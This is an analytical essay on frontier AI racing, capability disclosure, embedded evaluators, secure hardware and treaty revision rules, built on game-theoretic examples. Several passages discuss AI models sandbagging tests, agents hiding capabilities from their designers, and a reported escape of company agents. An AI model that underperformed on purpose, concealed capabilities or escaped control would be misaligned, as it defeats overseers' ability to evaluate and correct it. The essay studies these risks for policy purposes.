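| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
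| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People also varied much more than any single model. The researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players. Companies advised by AI agents in a race might therefore react differently to the same disclosure depending on which model they used.

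It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison.

Neither experiment tests disclosure directly, because players could always see each other's positions. A direct test would hide positions in some races. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, so players had no reason to restrain themselves for mutual protection. The human results do suggest that people copy a rival's risky behaviour when they see it. That helps a pacing agreement if it makes the threat of retaliation believable, but one visible breach could also set off a race.

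### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

The models disagree partly because they concern different kinds of information. In the part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* about hidden models, the firms start level, and disclosure reveals whether a rival has broken the pace by speeding up. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as fixed before the race, so disclosure reveals how capable a rival already is. Disclosure can deter a firm from speeding up, because others would notice, but it can't change how close the firms were when the race began.

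The chance to respond matters for the same reason. States in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so a state that cuts corners never faces retaliation. AI developers make such choices continually and can reverse them, as OpenAI did when it resumed work after its pause in the autumn of 2026. On this point, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the more optimistic model, is more realistic than *Racing to Ruin*, in which stops are permanent. However, a company that has fallen behind may need months to obtain the computing power to respond.

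The paper's treatment of hidden models is less realistic. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a model can endanger others before its developer deploys it. That should make secret racing less attractive, since the danger starts sooner. But hidden models also help build their successors, so a secret lead could grow faster than the paper's formal model assumes. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

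The analysis of hidden models also assumes that the firms start level. In the paper's main model, one firm may already be ahead, and pacing then requires the leader to let the other catch up, which it will not always do. A High developer facing a Low one has a similar problem. Disclosure alone would not solve it, because the leader would learn exactly how much it was giving up.

How the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues applies today depends mostly on how decisive the AI race has become. They associate decisiveness with fast, predictable progress. When they wrote, surveyed experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at all job tasks by 2060, and they warned that unfounded hype could make the race more dangerous. By late 2026, AI was measurably speeding up research at one of the leading companies, so a small lead may now be worth a great deal. But several companies were still competing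 near the frontier, and none had won anything like the single prize in the model. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Most of these results also concern only two rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates the share that racing labs would put into research as their number grows. It is 11% with two labs, 50% with three (an assumption used to set the model's parameters), and 95%, the model's maximum, with four or five. The steep rise suggests that results for two firms may be too optimistic for the five or so companies that a pacing agreement would have to include.

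### Disclosure with and without a revision to vote on

Emery-Xu and colleagues worry most about two rivals discovering that they are close in capability. That is also the case in which A and B would both accept the stricter revision. Whether disclosure helps may therefore depend on whether an enforceable proposal is ready when it happens.

Suppose that A and B learn they are equally capable, have no revision to vote on, and race so much harder that each loses 2 (another invented figure) compared with the current rules before disclosure. They are equal half the time, so disclosure alone lowers their combined expected payoff by 2. If they can vote on the revision immediately after learning each other's types, equal developers accept it and gain 3 each, so disclosure followed by a vote raises their combined expected payoff by 3. When the developers are unequal, the leader refuses in either case.

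This is a reason to settle the terms of a limit before revealing how close developers are to one another. Until then, they could disclose whether they were keeping to an agreed pace without publishing a ranking. The Paris Call reverses this order by providing for shared evaluation results but no limit on speed. Those results may reveal too little to make the race worse, but for the same reason they are unlikely to slow it.

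## Can capabilities be proved without giving away secrets?

A and B gain from comparing capabilities only if they can trust what they learn, and they can't rely on talk alone because a Low developer will claim to be High. A demonstration is harder to fake. If a High developer's model can find software flaws that no public model can find, the developer can have it do so in front of witnesses, which a Low developer can't. A High developer can still pass for Low by hiding its best model. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory of AI agents on the same asymmetry, that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one.

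### What proof does for A and B

Suppose A and B agree that the stricter revision will always take effect. Each may first prove that it is High, and a developer that offers no proof is treated as Low. If only one proves that it is High, the other pays that developer 6. The table gives a developer's payoff when its rival is honest.

| True type and what it does | Rival is High | Rival is Low | Average |
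|---|---|---|---|
| High, proves it | +3 | −5 + 6 = +1 | 2 |
| High, shows nothing | 3 − 6 = −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Low, shows nothing | 7 − 6 = +1 | +3 | 2 |
| Low, claims High (if a claim were enough) | +7 | 3 + 6 = +9 | 8 |

If a bare claim were enough, a Low developer would lie, because it would expect 8 instead of 2. Requiring proof prevents this. A High developer could still hide its model, but it would then expect −4 instead of 2. So both types are honest, each expects 2, and the developers get the full joint gain of 4 without a subsidy. The best scheme based on claims alone reached only 3⅓.

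In the simplest of those schemes, the leader paid the laggard because the fee made the leader's claim believable. Proof makes the fee unnecessary, so the laggard can compensate the leader instead. Unequal developers then get a payoff of 1 each, which is more than they would get under the current rules. Any payment between 5 and 7 would leave both better off. Neither has a reason to reopen the deal afterwards, because going back to the current rules would lower their combined payoff.

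A court might still object to one competitor paying another to slow down. Even without payments, proof would let A and B apply the revision whenever they are equal, for a joint gain of 3.

The scheme with payments does better than the best scheme based on claims only if High developers can prove their type more than about 82% of the time. A High developer without proof would have to pay a High rival that had it and would get nothing from a Low one, so it would veto the revision. If each High developer had only an 80% chance of being able to prove its type, the expected joint gain would fall to 3.26, slightly less than under the claims-based scheme.

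### When silence gives a developer away

Developers can also end up proving their capabilities without any agreement to do so. Suppose their capability scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, every developer can prove its score, and a government rewards each one according to the score it believes that developer has. If nobody disclosed anything, the government would assume 50, so every developer above 50 would prove its score. The average among the rest would then be 25, so those above 25 would prove theirs too. This continues until the government assumes that any developer that doesn't disclose has a score of zero.

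Economists call this process *unravelling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace it to work published in 1981 and list several reasons why it can stop early. One is that disclosure may harm the party that discloses. Suppose a developer loses 20 by proving its score, perhaps because rivals learn something from the proof. Developers with scores below 40 then stay silent. Their average score is 20, so a developer with a score of exactly 40 gets 20 whether it stays silent or proves its score (40 minus 20).

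Another reason is doubt about whether a developer has evidence to show. If a quarter of developers have no way to prove their scores, silence no longer proves that a score is low, so a developer with a low score can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. In the example, developers with scores below about 33 stay silent.

Proof may also reveal more than the developer wants to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One has a strong army and could get a better settlement by proving it, but inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. The country with the strong army therefore refuses inspection. If the other country doubts that the army is strong, it makes a low offer and the two go to war. An AI developer that opened its systems to prove what they could do might similarly reveal how it had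 trained them.

The biggest obstacle for AI rules is that unravelling works only if developers want to look capable. When a rule puts the heaviest duties on the most capable companies, the Low developer is the one that has to show it isn't hiding a better model, which no demonstration can establish. A test result establishes only a minimum level of capability, because the developer may have submitted a weaker model, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

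Bergemann and colleagues analyse sandbagging by an AI agent whose designer tests it before deciding which actions to permit. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, the designer gives them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide what they can do. The designer then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If their aims are instead further from the designer's, the designer would restrict them more, so they pretend to be weak. Testing then doesn't help, and the designer can do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions.

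The same reasoning applies to companies. The payment of 6 rewards a developer for showing its capability, but a special duty on High developers penalises it for doing so. A regulator that wants honest tests from developers should therefore attach a benefit to a high score, or find evidence that does not depend on their cooperation.

### What an evaluator inside the company can add

An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can look for models that the company has not disclosed. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) classifies lies by who could refute them, which helps explain why this access matters. A High developer that poses as Low may otherwise be the only party with evidence against its claim, but an embedded evaluator may have such evidence too.

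Banerjee and colleagues study a government that has to rely on two or more parties for facts it does not know. They prove that the government can always reach the decision it wants, as long as at least one party has different evidence in any two situations that call for different decisions. The government asks each party to describe the situation and submit evidence, and it threatens fines that nobody pays in equilibrium. The parties may be biased. In the paper's example, a construction firm always wants to build and an environmental group always wants to protect.

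A developer and its embedded evaluator fit this model better than A and B do, because both know what the developer's models can do. But the result assumes that each party acts alone, so it gives no protection against an evaluator that agrees with the developer to make the same false claims.

### Who may publish, and who may redact

In September 2026, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators published on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded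 at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. A week later it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to examine that information on the public's behalf and report reasoned conclusions.

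Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

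OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in mid-November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Who decides to publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Employee-like | The evaluator | Require narrow redactions, which the evaluator may question in public |
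| Anthropic, middle tier | More than the lowest tier | The evaluator | Require redactions, which the evaluator may question in public |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | Refuse publication |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope | The assessor | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

The evaluator's right to question redactions in public gives the company a reason to keep them few, since a complaint would make readers suspicious. This incentive works only if the evaluator can say roughly what is missing. METR had some practice in this from March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

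Delays matter too, because an agreed pace is hard to sustain if each company learns late that the other has sped up.

### How much did METR's assessment reveal?

METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic shows how much can be published when an evaluator has extensive access and the company controls which details are released. The assessment began before the October arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but the October terms allow only narrow redactions, so later reports may contain more.

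METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

A rival would still have learned a good deal. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence of the true gain, but they show that staff found the new model far more useful.

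How much readers learned from the assessment depended on what they already believed. thezvi notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 for the increase in its rate of progress, not far below METR's 1.9. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, so the assessment was a large surprise for readers who had thought the same.

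The most important gap was the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR saw no significant ones, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A rival deciding whether to accept a three-year limit would want that analysis more than the current rate of progress. The full evidence might not have settled whether progress would accelerate further, though, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

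METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have made that correction, because it required the private version of the report.

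A different METR investigation, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), needed far fewer redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and except where the report noted otherwise, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR was investigating whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, so a reader could learn the answer without learning how to build a better model. Evidence about what makes research faster is much harder to share without revealing how to do so.

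### Is a verdict enough without the evidence?

A developer may not need to know how its rival's systems work to vote on a revision. Suppose a trusted evaluator announces whether developers A and B are each High or Low, and each verdict is right with probability x. If both verdicts are High, a High developer believes that its rival is also High with probability x. It accepts the revision if x is above 62.5%, so even a fairly unreliable verdict could change its vote.

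Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge their reasoning. If an evaluator published only a general verdict, nobody could easily tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without getting caught. Cotra also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is still no shared account of the risks and of what each company is doing about them. Companies find it hard to exchange such details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published material.

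This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details would help others go faster. Both arguments can be right about different evidence. A description of how an evaluator tested for dangerous behaviour would help outsiders judge the verdict without giving competitors much, but a list of the changes that doubled the speed of research would mostly help competitors.

Even a bare verdict reveals some information. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that learning that something is possible can save a competitor years of failed attempts. During the Second World War, an announcement that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes even without technical details. METR's finding that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power, caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is a similar hint about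 where to invest.

Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works with several frontier developers would be a valuable target, because one break-in could expose the secrets of all of them.

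### When the law requires disclosure

Governments can compel developers to disclose information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

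A subpoena can require a company to hand over information it would never choose to publish, and the company cannot opt out. But the FTC was investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so its demands might not cover what a rival or a safety regulator most wants to know. The documents also go to the agency, so they would help A and B only if the agency could tell each of them something reliable about the other.

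Reporting duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply before anyone suspects a violation. Their weakness is that the developer writes the report. Suppose a High developer faces a special duty that costs it 5 if it reports its model, and that the regulator would find one hidden model in four. Hiding the model avoids the duty three-quarters of the time, so the fine for hiding it would have to be at least 15 to deter this. If the regulator found half of them, a fine of 5 would be enough. An embedded evaluator that can pass what it finds to the regulator could therefore make a modest fine effective by helping the regulator find more hidden models.

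*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different information to different recipients. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would learn about training methods and planned training runs. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part.

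The two kinds of information are hard to separate. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions can be both a safety measure and a capability. If A or B reported a dangerous capability, the report might prove that the party making it was High. A might not want B to know that about it under the current rules, but would want B to know under a revision with a payment of 6.

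### Disclosure only to those who have committed themselves

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each party make its disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. They call the tool for doing this a *device*. It could be a computer program that the other party's program can read. For A and B, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Each developer learns its own type and submits a device without seeing the other's.
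2. Each device checks whether the other one is committed to the agreed plan, which here means disclosing its developer's type and accepting the revision with the payment of 6.
3. If both are, the devices disclose the types and carry out the plan.
4. If one is not, the other device tells it nothing and vetoes the revision, so the current rules stay in force.

A developer therefore never reveals its type to a rival that might take the information and leave without an agreement. In the example of the two countries, the strong one would admit inspectors only if its opponent had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

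DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can achieve any feasible set of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each type expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These include efficient results that no scheme based on the parties' own claims could reach, because the devices reveal true types and nobody needs an incentive to report honestly. This guarantee is stronger than that of A and B's payment scheme, where a developer can still hide a model and the payment has to make hiding unprofitable.

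In the simplest version, a device recognises only exact copies of an agreed design. To cooperate with a different design, a program has to predict what the other program will do while the other is trying to predict it, which could go on forever. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal so that they all do this at the same time. This ends the chain of predictions but lets a cheat gain a little, at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if the probability is 1%.

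The practical obstacles are greater. A party has to show that the program it shares really controls its behaviour, and reading the program may reveal the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of AI agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment that erases itself if one of them tries to send out forbidden information. They say that neither human institutions nor AI systems could do this when they wrote. Independently built devices might also fail to understand each other. A and B would still have to agree on a plan in advance, since any payment between 5 and 7 suits both but they would prefer different figures when one is ahead.

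### Hardware that forgets if there is no deal

Stephenson and colleagues start from a problem in selling ideas. An investor will not pay for an invention before examining it, and after examining it can use it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing, and the two miss a profitable deal. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the inventor can detect a violation and win in court.

Their solution uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer chip that runs programs without letting outsiders see the data inside. The deal has five steps:

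1. The inventor and the investor each appoint an AI agent to act for them inside the protected hardware.
2. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
3. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor.
5. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

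Suppose an invention would be worth 100 with the investor's help, and the inventor could earn 40 from it alone. The deal creates an extra 60, which the agents split equally, so the investor pays 70 and gains 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents serve their owners faithfully, the inventor discloses everything and both parties do better than without the hardware. The result still holds if the agents make moderate errors, because the investor's budget limits overpayment and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

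No hardware is perfectly secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that stealing it would require a certain number of them to collude. This protects secrets up to a maximum value, which rises with the number of colluders needed, the chance of catching them and the penalty. An inventor whose secret is worth more than that should disclose only part of it. The method behind a leading AI model could be worth many billions of dollars, so penalties that deter theft of an ordinary invention might not be enough.

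A and B could adapt the design to compare capabilities rather than sell them. Each would load its best model into the hardware, a program would run agreed tests, and the hardware would output only whether one developer owed the other 6. The models and the detailed results would never leave the hardware. Each developer would still learn its rival's type, because it could work it out from the payment and its own type. No design can hide a fact that visibly changes the outcome, though hardware can still protect how a developer achieved its capabilities.

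The hardware also can't verify that a developer has loaded its best model. This does no harm when the payment rewards High developers for showing that they are High. But if the revision put heavier duties on whoever scored higher, a High developer would load a weaker model, and the program's result would be correct for that model but misleading about the developer's capabilities.

Another cryptographic tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. For example, a seller could prove that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and the buyer might assume it is a forklift when it is an elephant. Likewise, a model that provably passed one test could still be poor at everything else. By contrast, the other side's agent can examine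 the whole model inside the protected hardware before choosing what to test.

### How a regulator could prove its own ability

Developers have the same doubts about the regulator. Even when A and B know that they are equal, they need to be at least 57% sure that the regulator can enforce the revision, and its word alone is no evidence that it can. A demonstration would be better evidence, because an agency that can't catch violations can't reliably catch them in a trial either.

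Suppose a neutral party hides a mock violation, such as an undeclared training run, and the regulator has to find it. In this example, whose figures are invented, a capable regulator finds it 80% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. The developers initially think the regulator is 50% likely to be capable, and each expects to lose 0.5 from the revision. If the regulator finds the violation, their estimate rises to 80% and each expects to gain 1.6. If it fails, their estimate falls to 20% and they refuse the revision.

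Unravelling helps here because regulators usually want to look capable. If strong regulators volunteer for trials, developers will take a refusal as a sign of weakness. A government could also announce that it had found the hidden run without explaining how, which would protect its intelligence methods. But cheats would learn from every failure what the regulator cannot detect, so it might be wise to publish only the overall success rate.

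Developers need the regulator to prove more than its ability to catch violations. Kolt and colleagues say that any government body that receives sensitive reports must have information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. A developer that trusts an agency to punish violations but not to keep its secrets will still disclose as little as it can.

### Independence from both sides

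An evaluator's verdict is useful only if readers think it would have changed had the facts been different. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment from developers, but KSL reports that they give it access to their models and credits for using them. An evaluator that might lose access has a reason to avoid offending the company. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. If A chose the evaluator that certified its type, B would suspect the evaluator of certifying A as High so that A could collect the payment of 6.

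Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, who are independent of the bank but not of the government. An AI evaluator that worked for the regulator would have a different bias. In the example, the regulator always wants the revision, so an evaluator loyal to it might certify both developers as High to win their votes. Developers would also show the evaluator less if they expected everything it saw to lead to stricter duties, as the ratchet effect predicts.

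A certificate can still persuade a developer that has some doubts about the evaluator. Suppose an honest evaluator never makes a mistake, but a High developer thinks there is a probability c that the evaluator serves the regulator and certifies everyone as High. After both developers receive certificates, it believes that its rival is High with probability 1/(1 + c). This exceeds the required 5/8 only if c is below 60%. If c is higher, the developer votes no, even when its rival is High and the evaluator has told the truth.

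## Can parties agree how to revise before they know who is ahead?

Certificates and payments are meant to fix a negotiation in which each developer already knows its own type. A and B could instead sign before they train the models in question. At that point each expects to gain 2 from the stricter revision, so both would agree to apply it whatever capabilities their models turned out to have.

Once the developers have trained their models, a Low developer is glad it signed, but a High one now expects to lose 1 and would like to leave.

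### When a developer would walk out

Suppose either developer can leave by accepting a penalty, and the current rules then return for both. A High developer that doesn't know whether its rival is High or Low stays if the penalty is more than 1 and it expects a High rival to stay too. If it expects a High rival to leave, it gains nothing by staying against a High rival and loses 5 against a Low one, an average loss of 2.5. If it knows its rival is Low, it loses 5 by staying.

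| Exit cost | High developer, unsure of its rival | High developer, knows its rival is Low |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 1 to 2.5 | Stays only if it expects a High rival to stay | Leaves |
| 2.5 to 5 | Stays | Leaves |
| Above 5 | Stays | Stays |

An evaluator's report can therefore break up an agreement that was stable before. A and B need a much higher exit cost to keep the agreement stable if they publish their capabilities than if they don't.

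It also matters who receives the penalty. If nobody does, a penalty too small to keep the leader in can be worse than no early agreement. Suppose A and B learn each other's types, the penalty for leaving is 4, and they cannot bargain over staying. They keep the revision if they are equal; otherwise the leader leaves. If the leader pays the 4 to the laggard, their expected joint gain is 3. If the 4 is lost, for instance as damage to the leader's reputation, the joint gain falls to 1, which is less than the 1.5 they would get from the plain vote.

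### When not knowing helps, and when it blocks reform

Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* supports the case for signing early. Parties that commit to a mechanism before they learn their private information can reach an incentive-efficient result, while those that wait may face further limits because bargaining over the mechanism reveals information. However, Crawford finds at least one set of bargaining rules under which informed parties can achieve the same incentive-efficient results as parties that committed early. Somebody has to impose those rules on the negotiation, though, and a High developer would rather keep its plain veto.

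Early uncertainty can also prevent a good reform. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, imagine a country voting on freer trade. The reform would make 60% of people better off by 0.2 each and 40% worse off by 0.2. Two-fifths of the population work in an industry that is sure to gain. The rest work in one that will shrink, where a third will move and gain while two-thirds lose, and nobody knows who will be who. Each of them expects

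⅓ × 0.2 − ⅔ × 0.2 = −0.067,

so 60% of the country votes against a reform that 60% would have liked.

Uncertainty can also lead people to pass a reform that hurts most of them. In a second example, 90% of the population don't know how they will fare. They are the 20% of the population who will gain 0.3 each and the 70% who will lose 0.067 each. Each uncertain person expects to gain 0.015, so the reform passes, but the majority then discovers that it has lost and can repeal the reform. A rejected reform isn't reconsidered in this way, because nobody finds out who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this biases politics towards the status quo. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses that later became the strongest defenders of open trade.

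Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, replies that uncertainty is less harmful when everyone is equally unsure. Each person then expects an equal share of the total gain, so in a simple vote, uncertainty blocks only policies that would reduce total income. The first trade example differs because two-fifths of the voters already know that they will gain, which leaves the others expecting to lose on average.

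The same thing happens to A and B if only one party's capability is uncertain, so early agreement works best when neither has a head start. Suppose everyone knows that B is Low, but A has not yet trained its model. A expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−5) = −1 and refuses to sign, although B expects 5 and their joint gain is still 4.

B could save this deal by paying A between 1 and 5 on signing. The payment would not depend on honest reporting, because A does not know its own type either. Paying for consent is much simpler before developers learn their types than afterwards, when Low developers pose as High to collect the money.

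### Automatic triggers

A trigger puts a revision into force when a measurement crosses a threshold the parties set in advance. Nobody votes at that point, so nobody can veto the revision to protect a lead. But the parties then depend on whoever takes the measurement.

Suppose the stricter rules take effect as soon as either developer reports, with evidence, that it has a High model. Without a reward for reporting, a High developer stays silent because it expects to lose from those rules. Low developers have nothing to report, so the rules never take effect.

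Outside measurement would help. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities itself, partly with private benchmarks that companies cannot prepare for, and possibly let third parties test internal models. It also suggests allowing a company to use a model to automate AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is easier to check than a capability, but developers keep retraining the systems they use in-house, so they could argue about when training finished.

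Triggers can also loosen rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines conditions for raising an international cap on training and finds that the more accurate ones are harder to verify. The decision should depend on progress in safety research, but that is hard to measure. A calendar date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to the danger. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, regardless of its purpose, and opponents of AI might try to keep the cap in place after lifting it had become safe.

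### Expiry dates

An expiry date changes what happens if the parties fail to agree. Its effect on A and B depends entirely on which rules expire.

If the stricter rules lapse unless both developers renew them, a High developer refuses, and the result is the same as in the plain vote. The current rules could instead lapse, with the stricter ones replacing them unless both developers vote to extend the current ones. Neither type would vote to extend, for the same reason that neither would vote to repeal the stricter rules once they were in force. The stricter rules therefore always take effect, for a joint gain of 4, as long as a developer would lose enough by leaving.

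Proposed limits on AI are usually temporary. Finke sees advantages in a fixed term that ends with a conference on renewal, because everyone can tell when the term is over and the parties can use the time to work out better conditions. But developers who expect the limit to end would spend the last months preparing to expand. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that states might race for a strong bargaining position before the renewal talks, which could cause the original deal to collapse. If one side is ahead by then, the new terms will favor it, and the parties will lose much of what they gained by agreeing early.

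### Letting a majority make technical changes

The parties could also agree in advance that future revisions will not need everyone's consent. Suppose A, B and the regulator each have one vote, and two votes are enough. The regulator always votes yes, so A's vote matters only if B votes no. A Low developer always votes yes, so B can vote no only if it is High. If A is High, its vote can matter only when B is High too, and in that case A gains 3 from the revision. A High developer therefore also votes yes, and the revision always passes.

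A High developer still expects to lose 1 overall, but it can no longer prevent this by voting no. Before learning their types, both developers would accept the procedure, since each expects to gain 2. The majority's power to make changes needs limits, because the developers would be more reluctant to accept if the majority could adopt any revision, as later proposals might be much worse for them.

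The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has different rules for changing existing limits and for adding new chemicals. UNEP's *Article 2* lets the parties adjust limits on producing and consuming chemicals the treaty already covers. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

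The original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The London Amendment, published by UNEP, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. An AI treaty would face a similar choice. If it required a majority to represent half of the world's computing power, a country that owned more than half could block every change.

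The fast procedure can change only what the treaty already covers. It could lower a cap on training computation, for example. But if danger came from something the treaty did not cover, such as AI systems improving themselves with little extra computation, the parties would need an amendment and would again have to ask each state for its consent.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the treaty itself. But a technical change, such as a change to the list of chemicals, passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full conference of member states decides, so one unwilling state can delay the change but cannot necessarily stop it.

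States first changed the list after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury in England, which involved a nerve agent that was not on it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals in October 2018, and the Council recommended this the following January. One state then objected, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the OPCW, which administers the convention. CBW Events identifies the state as Russia. Russia had made a rival proposal covering five families. The Council declined to adopt it, and Burundi objected to that outcome on the same day.

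The deadlock ended in a trade. Russia dropped the most disputed of its five groups in September 2019, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November, as McLeish recounts in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. Russia shifted its position after the other states accepted its alternative, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Its objection had evidently been useful for bargaining. Without it, the original proposal would have passed in about six months. It took 13 instead, and the change needed another 180 days to enter into force. The procedure eventually worked despite a major power's initial resistance, but frontier AI can change a great deal in the year and a half it took.

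### Conditional commitments

A developer may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do. A conditional commitment removes the fear of slowing down alone, but a leader could still lose its lead. A High developer will therefore agree only if the condition also covers capabilities. For example, A and B could promise to accept the stricter rules only if an evaluator finds them equally capable. Both types would make this promise even after learning their own type.

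Such promises are fragile when they depend on many parties. Suppose each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of being willing to join. A pact that takes effect only if all five join has a 33% chance of starting. If four are enough, the chance rises to 74%, but a company that stays out may then pull ahead. The parties also have to agree on who decides whether the others have met the condition. Otherwise, a company that regrets its promise can claim that the others have not met it.

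### Making it costly to leave

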